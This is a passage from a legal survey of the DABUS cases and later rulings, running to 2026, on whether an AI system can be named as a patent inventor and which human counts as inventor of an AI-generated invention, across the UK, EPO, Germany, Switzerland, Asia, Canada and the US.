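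Lord Justice Arnold explained in the Court of Appeal why this rule does not extend to inventions. Only one person at a time can have exclusive possession of a calf, and that is normally the person who possesses the cow. An invention is information, which any number of people can use at once, and English law does not recognise property in information. He gave the example of someone who takes a digital photograph with a borrowed camera. The photographer may own the copyright, but owning the camera does not give the lender any claim to it.

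Lord Justice Birss, who sat with Arnold, was less sure that Thaler had no legal claim to the invention. He imagined a burglar who breaks into Thaler's office, reads DABUS's description of an invention and files a patent application for it. Thaler could sue the burglar for breach of confidence. Birss thought it would be odd if a court could find that the burglar had wronged Thaler but not that Thaler had the better claim to the patent. He did not need to decide the point, but it is the best argument for Thaler's ownership. There is a partial answer in an Australian case discussed in Arnold's judgment, in which a thief stole budwood from a nectarine grower and grafted it onto his own trees. The grower recovered the wood because the thief had misused a trade secret, and the court did not have to treat the genetic information as the grower's property.

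On December 20, 2023, the UK Supreme Court held that an inventor under the 1977 Act must be a natural person. Lord Kitchin, writing for a unanimous five-justice panel, gave "deviser", the Act's word for an inventor, its ordinary meaning of a person who devises something. He rejected Thaler's argument from accession because that rule covers new physical property produced by existing physical property. More fundamentally, he reasoned, even an employer's right depends on a human employee having made the invention, and here there was no inventor through whom Thaler could claim.

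### Applications that name nobody

Thaler's fallback position was to name no inventor. Late in the European appeal, he filed a new form stating that DABUS had conceived the invention autonomously and that he claimed the patent as the machine's owner and creator.

The Board accepted part of this. The duty to name an inventor exists to protect human inventors, so it arguably does not apply when there isn't one. But an applicant who is not the inventor must also state where the right to the patent comes from, and Article 60 does not recognise owning a machine as a source. The European Patent Office checks only whether these statements describe a situation that the convention covers, not whether they are true. A company can therefore name an employee as the inventor without producing any evidence, but an application that names a machine fails even if the machine did make the invention.

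The Board acknowledged that this leaves a gap. The convention makes new and inventive products patentable however they came about, so an AI-generated invention is arguably patentable even though nobody has a right to the patent. The Board left legislators to decide whether this was a real problem and how to solve it. Thaler's own campaign, the Artificial Inventor Project, announced in *European Patent Office Legal Board of Appeal Issues Decision in J08/20 DABUS* that the decision "Offers Path Forward". That was optimistic, since the Board had refused the only version of the application that named no inventor.

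Birss would have let the British applications proceed. He agreed with his colleagues that DABUS was not an inventor, although people sometimes cite his dissent as support for AI inventors. He disagreed with them about what the patent office may ask of an applicant, and he based his view on the history of the legislation, which neither side had argued.

Under the Patents Act 1949, the applicant had to name the true inventor and, when applying as an assignee, file that person's written consent. In 1970 a government committee recommended dropping most of these requirements because the office could not check the information and honest mistakes could endanger a patent. Parliament passed a more lenient rule in 1977, under which the applicant must identify "the person or persons whom he believes to be the inventor" and indicate how he acquired his right. Birss reasoned that Thaler had honestly reported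 his belief that no person was the inventor, so the office had no name to print, and that Thaler had also said how he claimed the right. Granting the patent would not endorse that claim, and anyone who thought they had a better one could challenge him. Birss admitted that, on this approach, nobody might ever test whether Thaler was entitled to the patent.

The two judges in the majority accepted much of this history and still disagreed. Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing distinguished an applicant who cannot say who the inventor was from one who positively asserts that no person was. Arnold reasoned that the office had taken Thaler's answer at face value, without questioning his honesty or his facts, and that the answer was legally impossible. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported Birss's reasoning before the UK Supreme Court, but Lord Kitchin sided with the majority. He stressed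 that Thaler had made no mistake about anyone's identity and had never doubted how the inventions came about.

The majority's reading fits the statute's wording better, because a statement that there is no inventor does not identify a person. But Birss was right that the office would accept a false answer far more readily than the one Thaler gave.

Only South Africa granted Thaler a patent with DABUS as the inventor, in 2021. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) calls it the first patent in the world with an AI inventor. South Africa grants patents without substantive examination, and IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) notes that the country does not examine claims about inventorship in international applications, so no official or judge had to give reasons for accepting DABUS. When Thaler cited the grant in the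 United States, the Federal Circuit replied that the South African office was not interpreting American law.

### Incentives, honesty and disclosure

Thaler and Abbott also argued that recognising AI inventors would be good policy, mainly because patents would reward companies for building inventive machines and publishing the results. Abbott had made this argument before. Thaler told the EPO that without patents, the products of that investment would belong to nobody.

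Among the judges in these cases, only Beach adopted this argument. The Federal Circuit called Thaler's policy arguments speculative and unsupported by the record. Lord Kitchin acknowledged that rapid advances in AI might have made these questions more important, but said the court's task was to interpret the 1977 Act as it stood. In Australia, the Commissioner of Patents argued that patents exist to encourage human effort and that a machine cannot be encouraged. That reply misses Abbott's point, which was that patents would encourage the people who build and pay for the machine.

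A better reply is that the incentive does not depend on who is named as inventor. A company wants a valid patent that it can own. Parliament or Congress could provide this without naming DABUS as inventor, either by treating the person who used or built the system as the inventor or by creating a separate right for the owner. These cases produced no evidence on whether such patents are needed at all.

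The argument from honesty is harder to dismiss. Thaler warned the EPO that if it refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, other applicants would hide what their machines had done and name a person instead. At the UK Supreme Court hearing, Lord Kitchin repeatedly asked why Thaler had not simply named himself. According to Managing IP's *UK Supreme Court wrestles with inventorship at DABUS showdown*, he suggested that Thaler had taken "a rather intransigent position" and run into a brick wall. Abbott answered that it would be dishonest for Thaler to name himself when he had not devised the inventions.

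A reply by the patent office's own lawyer in the Court of Appeal strengthens Abbott's complaint. Birss had asked what would happen if an applicant in Thaler's position falsely named himself as inventor. Counsel replied that revocation was unlikely, because only someone with a better claim to the patent could seek it on that ground, and it was hard to imagine who that would be. Thaler might therefore have saved his British applications if he had made that false statement instead of being candid.

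But the argument assumes that Thaler would have been wrong to name himself as inventor, and nobody tested the facts on which that depends. He could have named himself truthfully if building DABUS, choosing what it should work on and selecting from its output amounted to devising the inventions. The EPO's Board similarly wrote that it knew of no case law preventing the user or owner of a device from designating himself as inventor, but it did not say when such a designation would be correct.

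Thaler argued that the public has a right to know how an invention came about. The Board found no basis for such a right in European patent law. A human inventor can ask the office to leave his name out of the published patent, and outsiders cannot require a wrong name to be corrected. An applicant can describe an AI system's role in the application, though the convention does not require it. Thaler could therefore have told the truth in the description, which answers his complaint that he could not tell it. But readers of other people's patents learn about an AI system's role only if the applicant chooses to mention it.

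The rulings also contain an argument against AI inventors that goes beyond the wording of any statute, which is that being an inventor involves more than having an idea. A human inventor can claim compensation from an employer, transfer the right to somebody else, and swear that the statements in the application are true. DABUS could do none of these things, so Thaler had to make the declaration for it and sign its rights over to himself. Naming DABUS as the inventor would have recorded the supposed source of the idea, but a human would still have had to act for it at every step.

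### What the courts left open

By the end of 2023, after appeals, the courts that had given reasons agreed that an applicant could not name a machine as inventor. They had not decided whether the person who used the machine could be the inventor. Lord Kitchin emphasised that Thaler had never claimed to have used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool", and said that if he had, the outcome might well have been different. The High Court judge who heard the case in 2020 had thought Thaler could perhaps have claimed to be the inventor. The Federal Circuit expressly did not rule on inventions that people make with the help of AI.

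None of these remarks establishes that a user is the inventor. The company whose employee typed one line and received a protein that binds GM2A must not name the agent as inventor, but the remarks leave open whether the employee conceived the protein under American law or was its actual deviser under British law. German and Swiss courts later came closer to answering that question, and Thaler later filed applications that named him as the inventor.

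| Jurisdiction | Date | Outcome | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2021 | Patent office granted a patent naming DABUS | None given; the office does not examine inventorship claims in international applications |
| Australia, single judge | July 30, 2021 | Thaler won | "Inventor" can mean a person or a thing, and this reading promotes innovation |
| European Patent Office | December 21, 2021 | Board dismissed both appeals | An inventor must have legal capacity, and owning a machine gives no right to a patent |
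| Australia, Full Court | April 13, 2022 | Five judges reversed the 2021 ruling; the High Court refused leave to appeal on November 11, 2022 | Every entitlement to a patent must derive from a human inventor |
| United States | August 5, 2022 | Federal Circuit upheld the refusal; the Supreme Court declined review in April 2023 | The statute defines an inventor as an "individual", meaning a human being |
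| New Zealand | March 2023 | High Court upheld the patent office's refusal | An inventor must be a natural person |
| United Kingdom | December 20, 2023 | Supreme Court dismissed the appeal, so the applications counted as withdrawn | An inventor must be a natural person, and owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to a patent |

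## Which human counts as the inventor of what an AI found, 2024–2026

In most countries Thaler refused to name himself as the inventor. In Germany and Switzerland he named himself as a last resort, and the courts there had to consider whether a person who used an AI system could be an inventor.

### Germany: a significant influence on the result

Thaler filed his German application for the food container on October 17, 2019. Claim 1 covers a container whose wall has a fractal profile, with corresponding bulges and hollows on its inner and outer surfaces. He proposed four ways to handle the inventor designation. The first named the AI DABUS, care of Thaler, and the second named nobody. The third named Thaler but added a sentence to the description saying that DABUS had created the invention. The fourth named him as the person who "prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the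 invention".

The Federal Patent Court accepted the fourth version in November 2021, and both Thaler and the president of the patent office appealed. On June 11, 2024, the German Federal Court of Justice dismissed both appeals in *DABUS*, so the fourth version stood.

The judges started from the existing German test for joint inventors, which requires a creative contribution that influenced the solution. A court applying this test should not check each feature of the claim to see whether it was already known. The judges concluded that, for an invention found with the help of AI, a person counts as the inventor if their contribution "has significantly influenced the overall success".

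The German Federal Court of Justice did not say what counts as a significant contribution. Commentators had suggested making, owning or possessing the AI system, programming it or training it on particular data, starting the search that led to the invention, and checking and choosing among the results. The court listed these suggestions but did not choose between them, because the kind and intensity of the contribution made no difference to the case. The patent office does not normally check whether a designation of inventor is correct, so it can accept a name without settling the question. The court therefore found only that Thaler's form clearly named a person, not that he had invented the container or that any contribution is enough.

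The third version failed and the fourth succeeded, although both describe the same events. The third states in the description that DABUS created the invention, so a reader cannot tell whether Thaler is claiming to be the inventor or denying it. The fourth says that he "prompted" DABUS, which presents the system as a means he used. The third version also failed for a procedural reason, because German law restricts changes to the description at that stage. The judges called the extra words about DABUS legally irrelevant but allowed applicants to include them. A German applicant can therefore be open about an AI system's part in the work, provided that the wording still identifies a person as the inventor.

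Thaler had objected that this forces applicants to lie. The judges replied that an applicant can truthfully name at least one person even if he believes the AI system made the main contribution.

### Switzerland: receiving the result and recognising it

Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2025), went further on June 26, 2025, and decided that Thaler was the inventor. The Swiss patent office had rejected his application the year before. On appeal he again asked for DABUS to be named, then for no one to be named, and finally for himself to be named, arguing that he owned the system. The judges refused the first two requests because the Swiss statute presupposes a human inventor and plainly requires the applicant to name one. They granted the third but rejected his reason for it, holding that paying for the means of making an invention does not make someone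 its inventor.

To find a better reason, the judges surveyed the academic literature, which offered three main candidates. One was the person who supplies the data, at least if they combine data sets and devise a special set-up for collecting them. Another was the user who sets the system a problem. Most authors preferred the person who sees the output and recognises it as a patentable invention. The judges found this view understandable, because patentability depends on the result rather than on how someone reached it, and people can patent inventions they made by accident. Summerfield had made much the same argument about Koza's controllers.

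The judges did not adopt it as a complete test, however. They left the threshold largely open and held that a person who has made several relevant contributions to an AI system's processing of data will probably qualify. Thaler had supplied data to DABUS and trained it. After the hearing, the court asked him for more evidence on how DABUS came to produce the invention. He replied in a written declaration that, in the last step, the system had turned its chains of ideas into ordinary language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". The judges concluded from this that he had accepted the finished solutions and recognised for himself that they amounted to an invention, which was enough to qualify him when combined with the data and training he had provided.

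There is little evidence that Thaler recognized the invention. A person can forward a document to a lawyer without working out what is new in it, and Thaler had told the EPO that DABUS itself identified the novelty of its inventions. He also said he had not given DABUS any problem to solve. The patent office called this technically impossible but never explained what human input the system would have needed. The judges doubted Thaler's account but left the point open, so he could be the inventor even if he had never thought about food containers until DABUS described one.

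The court sent the application back for examination with Thaler's name on it, and he could still fail to get a patent. Because he had won only his third choice, the court treated him as one-sixth successful and charged him five-sixths of the costs.

The Federal Administrative Court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), defines an inventor slightly more simply, as someone who contributes substantially to the AI process, recognises the outcome as a patentable invention and applies for protection. The employee in the GM2A example, who typed a one-line instruction and forwarded the results to a laboratory, doesn't clearly fit this definition. He may have recognised the protein as valuable once the tests came back, but he supplied no training data and did no training. The agent's developer trained it but never saw the protein. Thaler qualified partly because he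 had both trained his AI and recognised the invention himself, which is unusual now that most people use agents built by somebody else.

### Is there always a human to name?

Both rulings depend on the view that AI systems cannot yet invent without human involvement. The German Federal Court of Justice wrote that, as far as science knew, no system searches for technical solutions "without any human preparation or influence". It cited legal articles from 2022 and 2023 and a 2019 study of AI and inventorship by Noam Shemtov. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht put it more strongly, citing the widespread opinion that AI systems cannot yet identify problems and develop solutions without a human contribution.

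The German statement is still literally true of the research agents of 2026, because people train the models, connect them to tools and start them. The Swiss version is now less accurate. AutoBinder Agent automates even the choice of a target. In the GM2A campaign, somebody still had to give the agent its target, but the agent formulated the narrower technical problems itself, such as what shape the protein should have and where it should touch the target.

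People do always prepare or influence the system, but it does not follow, as the German judges concluded, that it will always be possible to find a human contribution that makes someone the inventor. That conclusion was plausible for Koza's team, who chose the problem, decided how to score the candidate designs, ran the program and read the answer. With a general-purpose agent, different people do these things, and nobody does some of them. The developers had no particular protein in mind, and the employee typed one sentence. The protein would not exist without them, but that is not enough to make either the inventor, because it would also not exist without the people who built the data centre, and nobody thinks they invented it.

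As Abbott observed, nobody would call someone an inventor for giving a friend such an instruction. If the employee becomes the inventor by sending the same instruction to an agent, that is only because no other person can be credited. A German court could refuse to call him the inventor, since the threshold for inventorship is still unsettled. But then the protein would have no inventor, a result that, according to the 2024 decision, does not occur.

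The Bundesverwaltungsgericht noted that the more autonomous a system becomes, the harder it is to identify a human contribution.

In *Thaler, Stephen L. (Re)* (2025), the Canadian Patent Office's Patent Appeal Board reviewed four documents from 2021 and 2022 that Thaler had submitted on AI in drug development. The Board found that they described AI systems making predictions and narrowing down candidates, but none inventing a drug on its own. That seems a fair reading of the documents, though we can learn little from it about later agents.

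### Korea, Japan, China, India and Canada

Elsewhere, Thaler continued to argue that DABUS was the inventor, and he lost. These rulings mostly do not address what a user must contribute, but they differ on what happens to an invention that really has no human inventor.

The Seoul High Court (2024) dismissed Thaler's appeal on May 16, 2024. It held that "inventor" in the Korean statute obviously means a natural person, that extending the term to AI would go beyond interpretation, and that owning an AI system gives no right to a patent because that right begins with the inventor. Any protection for AI inventions would have to come from legislation. According to Kim (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Be an Inventor*, the lower court, whose reasoning the High Court adopted, also feared that recognising AI inventors might cause human intelligence to atrophy and turn patents into a tool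 for the few large companies that control powerful AI. Thaler appealed to the Korean Supreme Court in June 2024.

Japan's Intellectual Property High Court (2025) reached the same result on January 30, 2025, but went further, concluding that nobody can patent an invention that an AI system made autonomously. Under the Japanese statute, the right to be granted a patent arises only when a natural person makes an invention. The court pointed out that the statute requires the inventor's *shimei*, a person's full name, while for applicants it also allows a *meishō*, the name of a legal entity. German judges avoid ruling out patents on such inventions by assuming that a human contributor always exists. The Japanese judges did not have to consider that assumption, because neither side disputed that DABUS had worked alone.

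The judges also explained why they would not fill the gap in the law themselves. The state grants patents for reasons of industrial policy, they said, and AI inventions might call for a different kind of right, perhaps without the usual 20-year term. They quoted a 2016 government report warning that AI could produce so much material that its owners would monopolise vast amounts of knowledge. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal on March 4, 2026, according to the Japanese software-law centre SOFTIC, so the judgment is now binding.

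China's patent regulations define an inventor as a person who made a creative contribution to the substantive features of the invention, and exclude anyone who only organised the work or provided facilities. Trial guidelines that the Chinese patent office issued at the end of 2024 apply the same rule to AI-assisted inventions and do not allow an AI system to be an inventor. As worded, the rule requires more than the German test, since owning or starting an AI system looks a lot like providing facilities.

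The Indian Patent Office refused the DABUS application on April 15, 2026, on two grounds, which the Indian patent firm Intepat sets out in *AI Inventor in India*. The first was that an AI system cannot hold rights, assign them or sign the declarations that the Indian statute requires of the "true and first inventor". The second was that the claimed container was obvious. The examiner compared it with an earlier cylindrical container and two other documents, and asked what a packaging engineer would have made of them. Calling the surface "fractal" described a variation in its shape, and Thaler had supplied no comparative data to show that the shape achieved anything. The application would therefore have failed in India even with a human inventor. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk summarised the refusal in July in *India's Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision*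 (2026).

Indian guidelines from July 2025 address the user's role more directly. On Intepat's reading, an invention is AI-assisted if a person directed the inventive process, selected the system's architecture, curated the training data or made the technical choices behind the claimed effect. If the person only provided the system and obtained the output, the invention is AI-generated, and Indian law does not protect it. What the employee with the one-line instruction obtained would probably count as AI-generated. But the guidelines mainly concern what can be patented, and Intepat cautions in a later article, *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India's DABUS Position* (2026), that India has no established test of how much a human must contribute. Thaler has appealed to the Delhi High Court, which on July 30 gave the patent office six weeks to reply and listed the case for September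 18, 2026.

Canada's Commissioner of Patents refused Thaler's application on June 5, 2025, following the board's recommendation. The board read "inventor" in its ordinary sense of a person and found no sign that the word had come to include machines, as "computer" once did. Thaler supported his ownership argument with a new analogy, that whoever owns a machine that mines bitcoin also owns the bitcoin. The board answered that the bitcoin network, not the machine, issues the coin and pays it to the machine's owner for a service. Thaler also submitted articles on the cost of training AI models to show that developers need patents. The board accepted that the models were expensive but found nothing linking a refusal of patents to lower investment. Thaler appealed on December 5, and Elmallah, Reingold and Burns (2025), in *Appeal Filed*, expected a single Federal Court judge to hear the case in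 the second half of 2026.

### Official studies of reform

Judges in Seoul and Tokyo told Thaler to take his case to the legislature. Japan's government has started to consider whether an AI can be an inventor. *AI as an Inventor of Patents* (Yabe, 2025) describes the Intellectual Property Strategic Program of June 2025, which does not rule out AI inventors altogether. An open question in the program is whether recognition could depend on an AI system's ability to set the agenda, select a solution and evaluate whether it works. The program also lists people who might be the inventors instead, including the developers who choose training data, the people who write prompts and those who review the output. The program called for a government patent subcommittee to reach conclusions, and the subcommittee planned to examine the consequences of legally recognizing AI inventors.

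The Japanese list is more useful than the usual argument over whether machines can invent, because it addresses the separate question of which human counts as the inventor. A legislature could settle that question without changing the rule that inventors must be human.

The Swiss government saw no need for change. According to a February 2025 report to the Federal Council, which the Bundesverwaltungsgericht cited, the exponential growth in applications for AI-based inventions indicated that patent law was working satisfactorily. This is weak evidence, because companies would file just as readily if the applications named the wrong inventors.

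### Inventors who cannot explain the invention

A low threshold for inventorship gives AI-assisted work an owner, gets the invention published and puts a person's name on the record. But the public can then infer much less from the name about what that person knows.

If a German court decided that starting the search is a significant contribution, the employee could be the inventor of the GM2A binder without knowing why it binds, whether it also binds to other proteins, or what to check if another laboratory cannot repeat the result. Nothing in the German or Swiss reasoning requires him to know these things. The patent application must describe the binder well enough for a skilled reader to make it, but an agent can write that description too.

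Patent law has never required inventors to understand their inventions deeply. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists did not know whether AZT would work, but they had the whole treatment in mind and could have answered questions about it. The American test of conception still requires this of an inventor. In Switzerland, Thaler qualified by training a system and passing on its output. He may well understand the container fully, since it is a simple object, but the court did not ask whether he did. The gap between receiving a solution and understanding it is far larger for a protein or a catalyst.

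Hardly anyone can challenge a doubtful inventor's name, either. The German patent office does not check whether the named inventor is the real one, and the remedy is available only to a person who claims to be the real inventor. If an agent devised the protein, there may be no such person. Korean law has a similar gap. The law firm Shin & Kim reports that the Supreme Court ruled on January 9, 2025, that only an examiner or the person rightfully entitled to a patent can seek to invalidate it on the ground that the wrong person applied. Even the actual inventor in that case could not do so, because his right had already passed, under an implied agreement with a company, to the company's employee who had filed the application.

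In Japan, Thaler repeated his warning about falsely named inventors and added that nobody could have the resulting patents declared invalid. The Intellectual Property High Court conceded that there might be no one entitled to bring such a case, but noted that an examiner can refuse the application and that a company sued for infringement can raise the false name in its defence. In Canada, Thaler argued that naming the builder of the AI system as the inventor might be an untrue statement with serious legal consequences. The Canadian Patent Office replied that this might be true but was not the question before it. An applicant who files in several countries could therefore make a statement that German judges consider reasonable but that is attacked as false elsewhere.

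Lawyers advise their clients to document more than the courts require. In *AI cannot be an inventor*, a commentary on the Swiss ruling, Züst, Ling and colleagues (2025) recommend recording how the user identified the technical problem, thought of solutions and directed the AI system. Thaler won even though he claimed to have done none of these things. The employee's record would contain only one sentence and an email to the laboratory. The protein chemist who chose the binding site and reworked the candidates could write several pages, and anyone with doubts about the protein would know from them what to ask her.

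## What happened to an applicant who disclosed the AI's role, 2023–2026

Thaler also named himself as inventor in Britain and at the European Patent Office, but without the success he had in Germany and Switzerland. On December 22, 2023, two days after he lost in the UK Supreme Court, he filed a form at each office giving his own name, with an addendum headed "A machine called 'DABUS' conceived of the present invention".

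In the addendum, Thaler wrote that he owned, built, trained and used DABUS but was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". He repeated his claim that the machine had only general training, worked on no set problem and identified for itself what was new. He argued that a person with the same training would have qualified as the inventor. He put a shorter version of this statement on the first page of the description. The British addendum referred to "this European patent application", so he apparently wrote one text for both offices.

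Thaler's original applications had failed, so he was using divisional applications. These split off from an earlier application and keep its filing date, provided the earlier one is still pending.

### "Obviously defective"

In 2022, Thaler had filed two forms on the same application, neither of which identified a person as the inventor. A British examiner objected to the new form, and in August 2024 a hearing officer, Andrew Bushell, agreed, refusing to accept what he called "this latest change of mind". Michael Tappin KC, sitting as a deputy judge, dismissed Thaler's appeal on September 1, 2025, in the High Court's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025).

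Thaler had to explain why he now believed he was the inventor. He said his view of the facts was the same, but the Supreme Court had changed his understanding of the law. The patent office replied that the Court had only confirmed that a machine cannot be an inventor, and had not changed what makes a person one. Tappin agreed that the explanation was not logical, but accepted that Thaler's belief might have changed anyway. He therefore judged the new form only by the documents Thaler had filed with it.

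Tappin took his test from Lord Kitchin's judgment in the UK Supreme Court. In discussing how an applicant acquires the right to a patent, Kitchin wrote that the office does not examine "genuine and plausible" statements about inventors and rights, but can intervene when a statement is "obviously defective or insufficient". For instance, the office can object if C applies and the only document is an assignment from A to B.

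Tappin saw no reason not to apply the same test to the inventor's name. He imagined an applicant who names himself and a Dr X as inventors, then adds that Dr X devised the invention and that he is only Dr X's employer. The office can reject the applicant's name without investigating, because his own statement contradicts it. Tappin thought Thaler had contradicted himself in the same way, since the addendum clearly identified DABUS as the "actual deviser".

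Thaler argued more persuasively that no British court had decided how much a person must contribute to an AI-generated invention. He suggested much the same possible thresholds as the German commentators, from owning the system to appreciating its output. If the law is that unsettled, an applicant can reasonably believe he qualifies as an inventor. Tappin declined to discuss the threshold and noted that the German and Swiss rulings arose under different statutes. He thought the words "not an inventor under traditional criteria" could only mean that Thaler's contribution was too small. That is the natural reading, though the phrase might also mean that AI-generated inventions need different criteria.

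A&O Shearman's *UK decides AI cannot be named an inventor of a patent* had noted the risk after the Supreme Court ruling, advising that mentioning an AI system elsewhere on the application form was unlikely to cause difficulty unless it made the application obviously defective.

Thaler would probably have failed to get a British patent whatever he wrote in the addendum. Tappin also held that the earlier British application had lapsed in June 2021, when Thaler missed the deadline for naming a person. He did not file the divisional until May 2022, so it could not keep the original date. The office had published the earlier application by then, and Bushell thought this publication was highly likely to destroy the novelty of the later one.

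### Whether silence would have worked

At the Supreme Court hearing in March 2023, Lord Kitchin asked the patent office's counsel, Stuart Baran, what the office would have done if Thaler had named himself from the start. Baran said "nothing" would have happened. The office does not ask whether the inventor was the applicant or a colleague, or even whether the named person exists. "We don't check the electoral roll," he said, and added that the office had no power to make such checks.

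Thaler relied on this answer when he changed his form. Bushell replied that Baran had been describing a form that simply named Thaler, which the office would have taken at face value. He said the answer did not require officials to disregard what Thaler had since told them.

Thaler then complained to Tappin that the office was treating him worse for being open. He said an applicant who named himself and kept quiet about the AI system would have faced no objection. Tappin wrote, "That is no doubt correct", but held that he should not be swayed by the fact that Thaler's voluntary statements had caused the form to fail. IPKat called Thaler a victim of his own honesty. A reader commented there that the office should have accepted the form, since an invention must come from a person and nobody disputed Thaler's claim to be that person, but Thaler had in fact disputed it himself in the addendum.

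Saying nothing about the AI's role would have worked in 2018, but might not have by December 2023, when the file already contained two denials that any person was the inventor. Tappin left open whether officials may use statements from related applications. *Section 13* of the British office's Manual of Patent Practice, updated in January 2026, allows them to consider what the applicant has stated about the application in question. An applicant who has credited the AI system with the invention may therefore find it hard to withdraw that statement.

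Tappin suggested that Britain might consider requiring applicants to identify AI-generated inventions, "as the USPTO has done", but the USPTO had not done so. Thaler's counsel had referred him to its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), under which applicants "rarely need to submit information regarding inventorship". The guidance did, however, require people involved in an application to disclose evidence that the named inventor had not contributed significantly because the supposed contribution came from an AI system. The USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) similarly imposed no general duty to report AI drafting tools, but required anyone who knew that an AI-drafted claim lacked a significant human contribution to disclose this.

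The USPTO's 2024 inventorship guidance did not require applicants to identify AI-generated inventions, but it did require them to cancel or amend any claim to which no person had contributed significantly. An applicant who fully disclosed the AI's role in such a claim would therefore have lost it. In November 2025 the USPTO replaced the guidance with a shorter notice, which also does not require applicants to identify AI-generated inventions.

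Tappin refused permission to appeal on November 21, 2025, in a second judgment titled *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). Thaler, who had changed lawyers, now argued that the office should have read the form and ignored the addendum. He had not raised this before, and Tappin saw no legal basis for ignoring a document submitted with the form. Thaler also argued that the addendum did not rule him out as a co-inventor and that, with DABUS excluded, he must be the only inventor. The German judges had reasoned in a similar way, but Tappin disagreed with Thaler's reading of the addendum. Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission.

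### Five versions at the European Patent Office

Examiners at the European Patent Office (EPO) refused Thaler's divisional application for the food container in November 2024. He appealed, eventually offering five versions of the inventor designation in order of preference. An EPO board of appeal dismissed the appeal on February 5, 2026, in decision *T 0528/25*. The board began by reasoning that developing an invention with AI also takes some human input, so it should in principle be possible to find a person whose contribution helped cause the invention and who can be named as its inventor.

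Thaler argued that he had met this standard by owning, training and using DABUS. The board declined to decide what contribution is enough. It asked only whether his papers, read together, clearly designated him as the sole inventor.

Thaler's preferred version was the form with the addendum of December 2023. The board found that the form and the addendum contradicted each other, and cited Tappin's judgment on the same text. It would have accepted a statement that someone had used AI, but not one that cast doubt on the name on the form. Thaler replied that the addendum could not change the form's meaning because he had not ticked the box for additional inventors. But he had titled the addendum "Designation of Inventor", and the board treated it as part of the form.

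He had also prepared a milder addendum, which left out the admission about traditional criteria and said he "had caused" DABUS "to conceive of the invention". He offered it both with and without a note in the description referring readers to the file. Both versions failed because he still wrote that DABUS had conceived the invention and identified its novelty, which the board called "the core work of an inventor".

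Thaler next dropped the addendum and filled in the European form with the German sentence that the German Federal Court of Justice had accepted. It described him as the person who caused DABUS to generate the invention. The board rejected this because applicants use the European form when they are not the inventor, or not the only one, so a reader could not be sure that Thaler was ruling out DABUS as an inventor. The German form is also for applicants who are sole inventors, and in Germany Thaler had added that the inventor was the applicant.

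This is the least convincing part of the decision. Only one human name was on the form, Thaler had not ticked a box for anyone else, and the board had just confirmed that a machine cannot be an inventor. Someone who uses a machine as a tool can also fairly be described as causing it to generate something.

On January 12, 2026, Thaler finally filed a form with only his name on it and crossed out the printed words about applicants who are not the sole inventor. The board acknowledged that this might, at first sight, solve the problem, but refused to consider it because it had already sent him its preliminary opinion in July 2025. After that, an applicant can change his case only in exceptional circumstances.

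Thaler said the circumstances were exceptional because no precedent showed how to name a human inventor and admit the AI system's involvement without the two conflicting. The board answered that he could have filed his name alone during examination. After the examiners rejected his other versions at their hearing, their chairman had twice invited him to submit a new one, and he declined both times. Accepting his name alone on appeal would have meant sending the case back for the examiners to decide their remaining objections.

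The board was right that Thaler had already had a chance to name a human inventor. But its answer gives little help to an applicant who wants to mention an AI system, because a bare name avoids the conflict only by leaving the system out. *DABUS at the European Patent Office*, by the law firm CMS, concludes that applicants should name a human and add no commentary that contradicts the name. Thaler may get another chance to do so, since Just Patent Law's *T 0528/25* (2026) notes that he has already filed a further divisional application.

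| Wording | United Kingdom | European Patent Office | Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler's name alone | No objection if he had filed it at the outset, according to the office's counsel | Board refused to consider it because it came too late | Not among his requests | Court accepted him as inventor after asking about DABUS's part |
| Thaler, who "caused DABUS to generate" the invention | Not among his requests | Board rejected it, along with "caused DABUS to conceive" | Court accepted it | Not among his requests |
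| Thaler, with a statement that DABUS conceived or created the invention | Court rejected it | Board rejected it | Court rejected it | Not among his requests |

### The case for the offices

The European board based its approach on legal certainty, because the designation determines who is entitled to the patent. A company that wants to buy or license the patent needs to know whose right it is acquiring, and it cannot learn this from a form that seems to designate both a man and a machine.

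Neither office is allowed to investigate whether the name on the form is accurate, so both have to rely on what applicants tell them. Thaler said that he was not the inventor by any traditional standard. If officials had accepted his name and ignored that explanation, they would have been relying only on the part of his account that supported granting him a patent. This answers his complaint of unfair treatment well, at least for the addendum of December 2023.

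In Britain, anyone may also apply under section 13(3) of the Patents Act for a certificate that a named person should not have been mentioned as the inventor, even if the patent office suspects nothing. The office then corrects the record. But someone outside the company would first have to learn what the AI system did, which is difficult if the applicant has taken the safe course of not mentioning it.

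Thaler gave the European board another reason for his explanations, arguing that misrepresenting oneself as an inventor is a crime in many jurisdictions, including the United States. The board did not address this point in its reasons. The point matters to anyone who also files in the United States, where a person may have to swear to being the inventor even if European officials accepted the name without question. The employee who typed one line and received a protein that binds GM2A could safely put his name on a European form without explanation. He would still have to decide whether he honestly believed he was the inventor, and neither Tappin nor the board was willing to say what would make that belief correct.

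## The United States: office guidance and the risk in court, 2024–2026

An American patent application must name someone who believes they are an original inventor. The employee who typed one line and received a protein that binds GM2A therefore needs to know what would make them its inventor. The USPTO issued guidance on this question in February 2024, then withdrew it and issued different guidance in November 2025. Neither version binds the courts. In April 2026, the Federal Circuit made mistakes about inventorship more serious in a case about railings that did not involve AI.

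### February 2024: a significant contribution to every claim

In its 2024 guidance, the USPTO accepted that an AI system may contribute in ways that would make a person an inventor if the person had done the same. Because an AI system could not lawfully be named as an inventor, the USPTO proposed to assess only what the people had done, using the Pannu factors, which courts had applied to people who worked together. The USPTO extended these factors to one person working with an AI system. That person had to contribute significantly to the conception of the invention but did not have to supply all of it.

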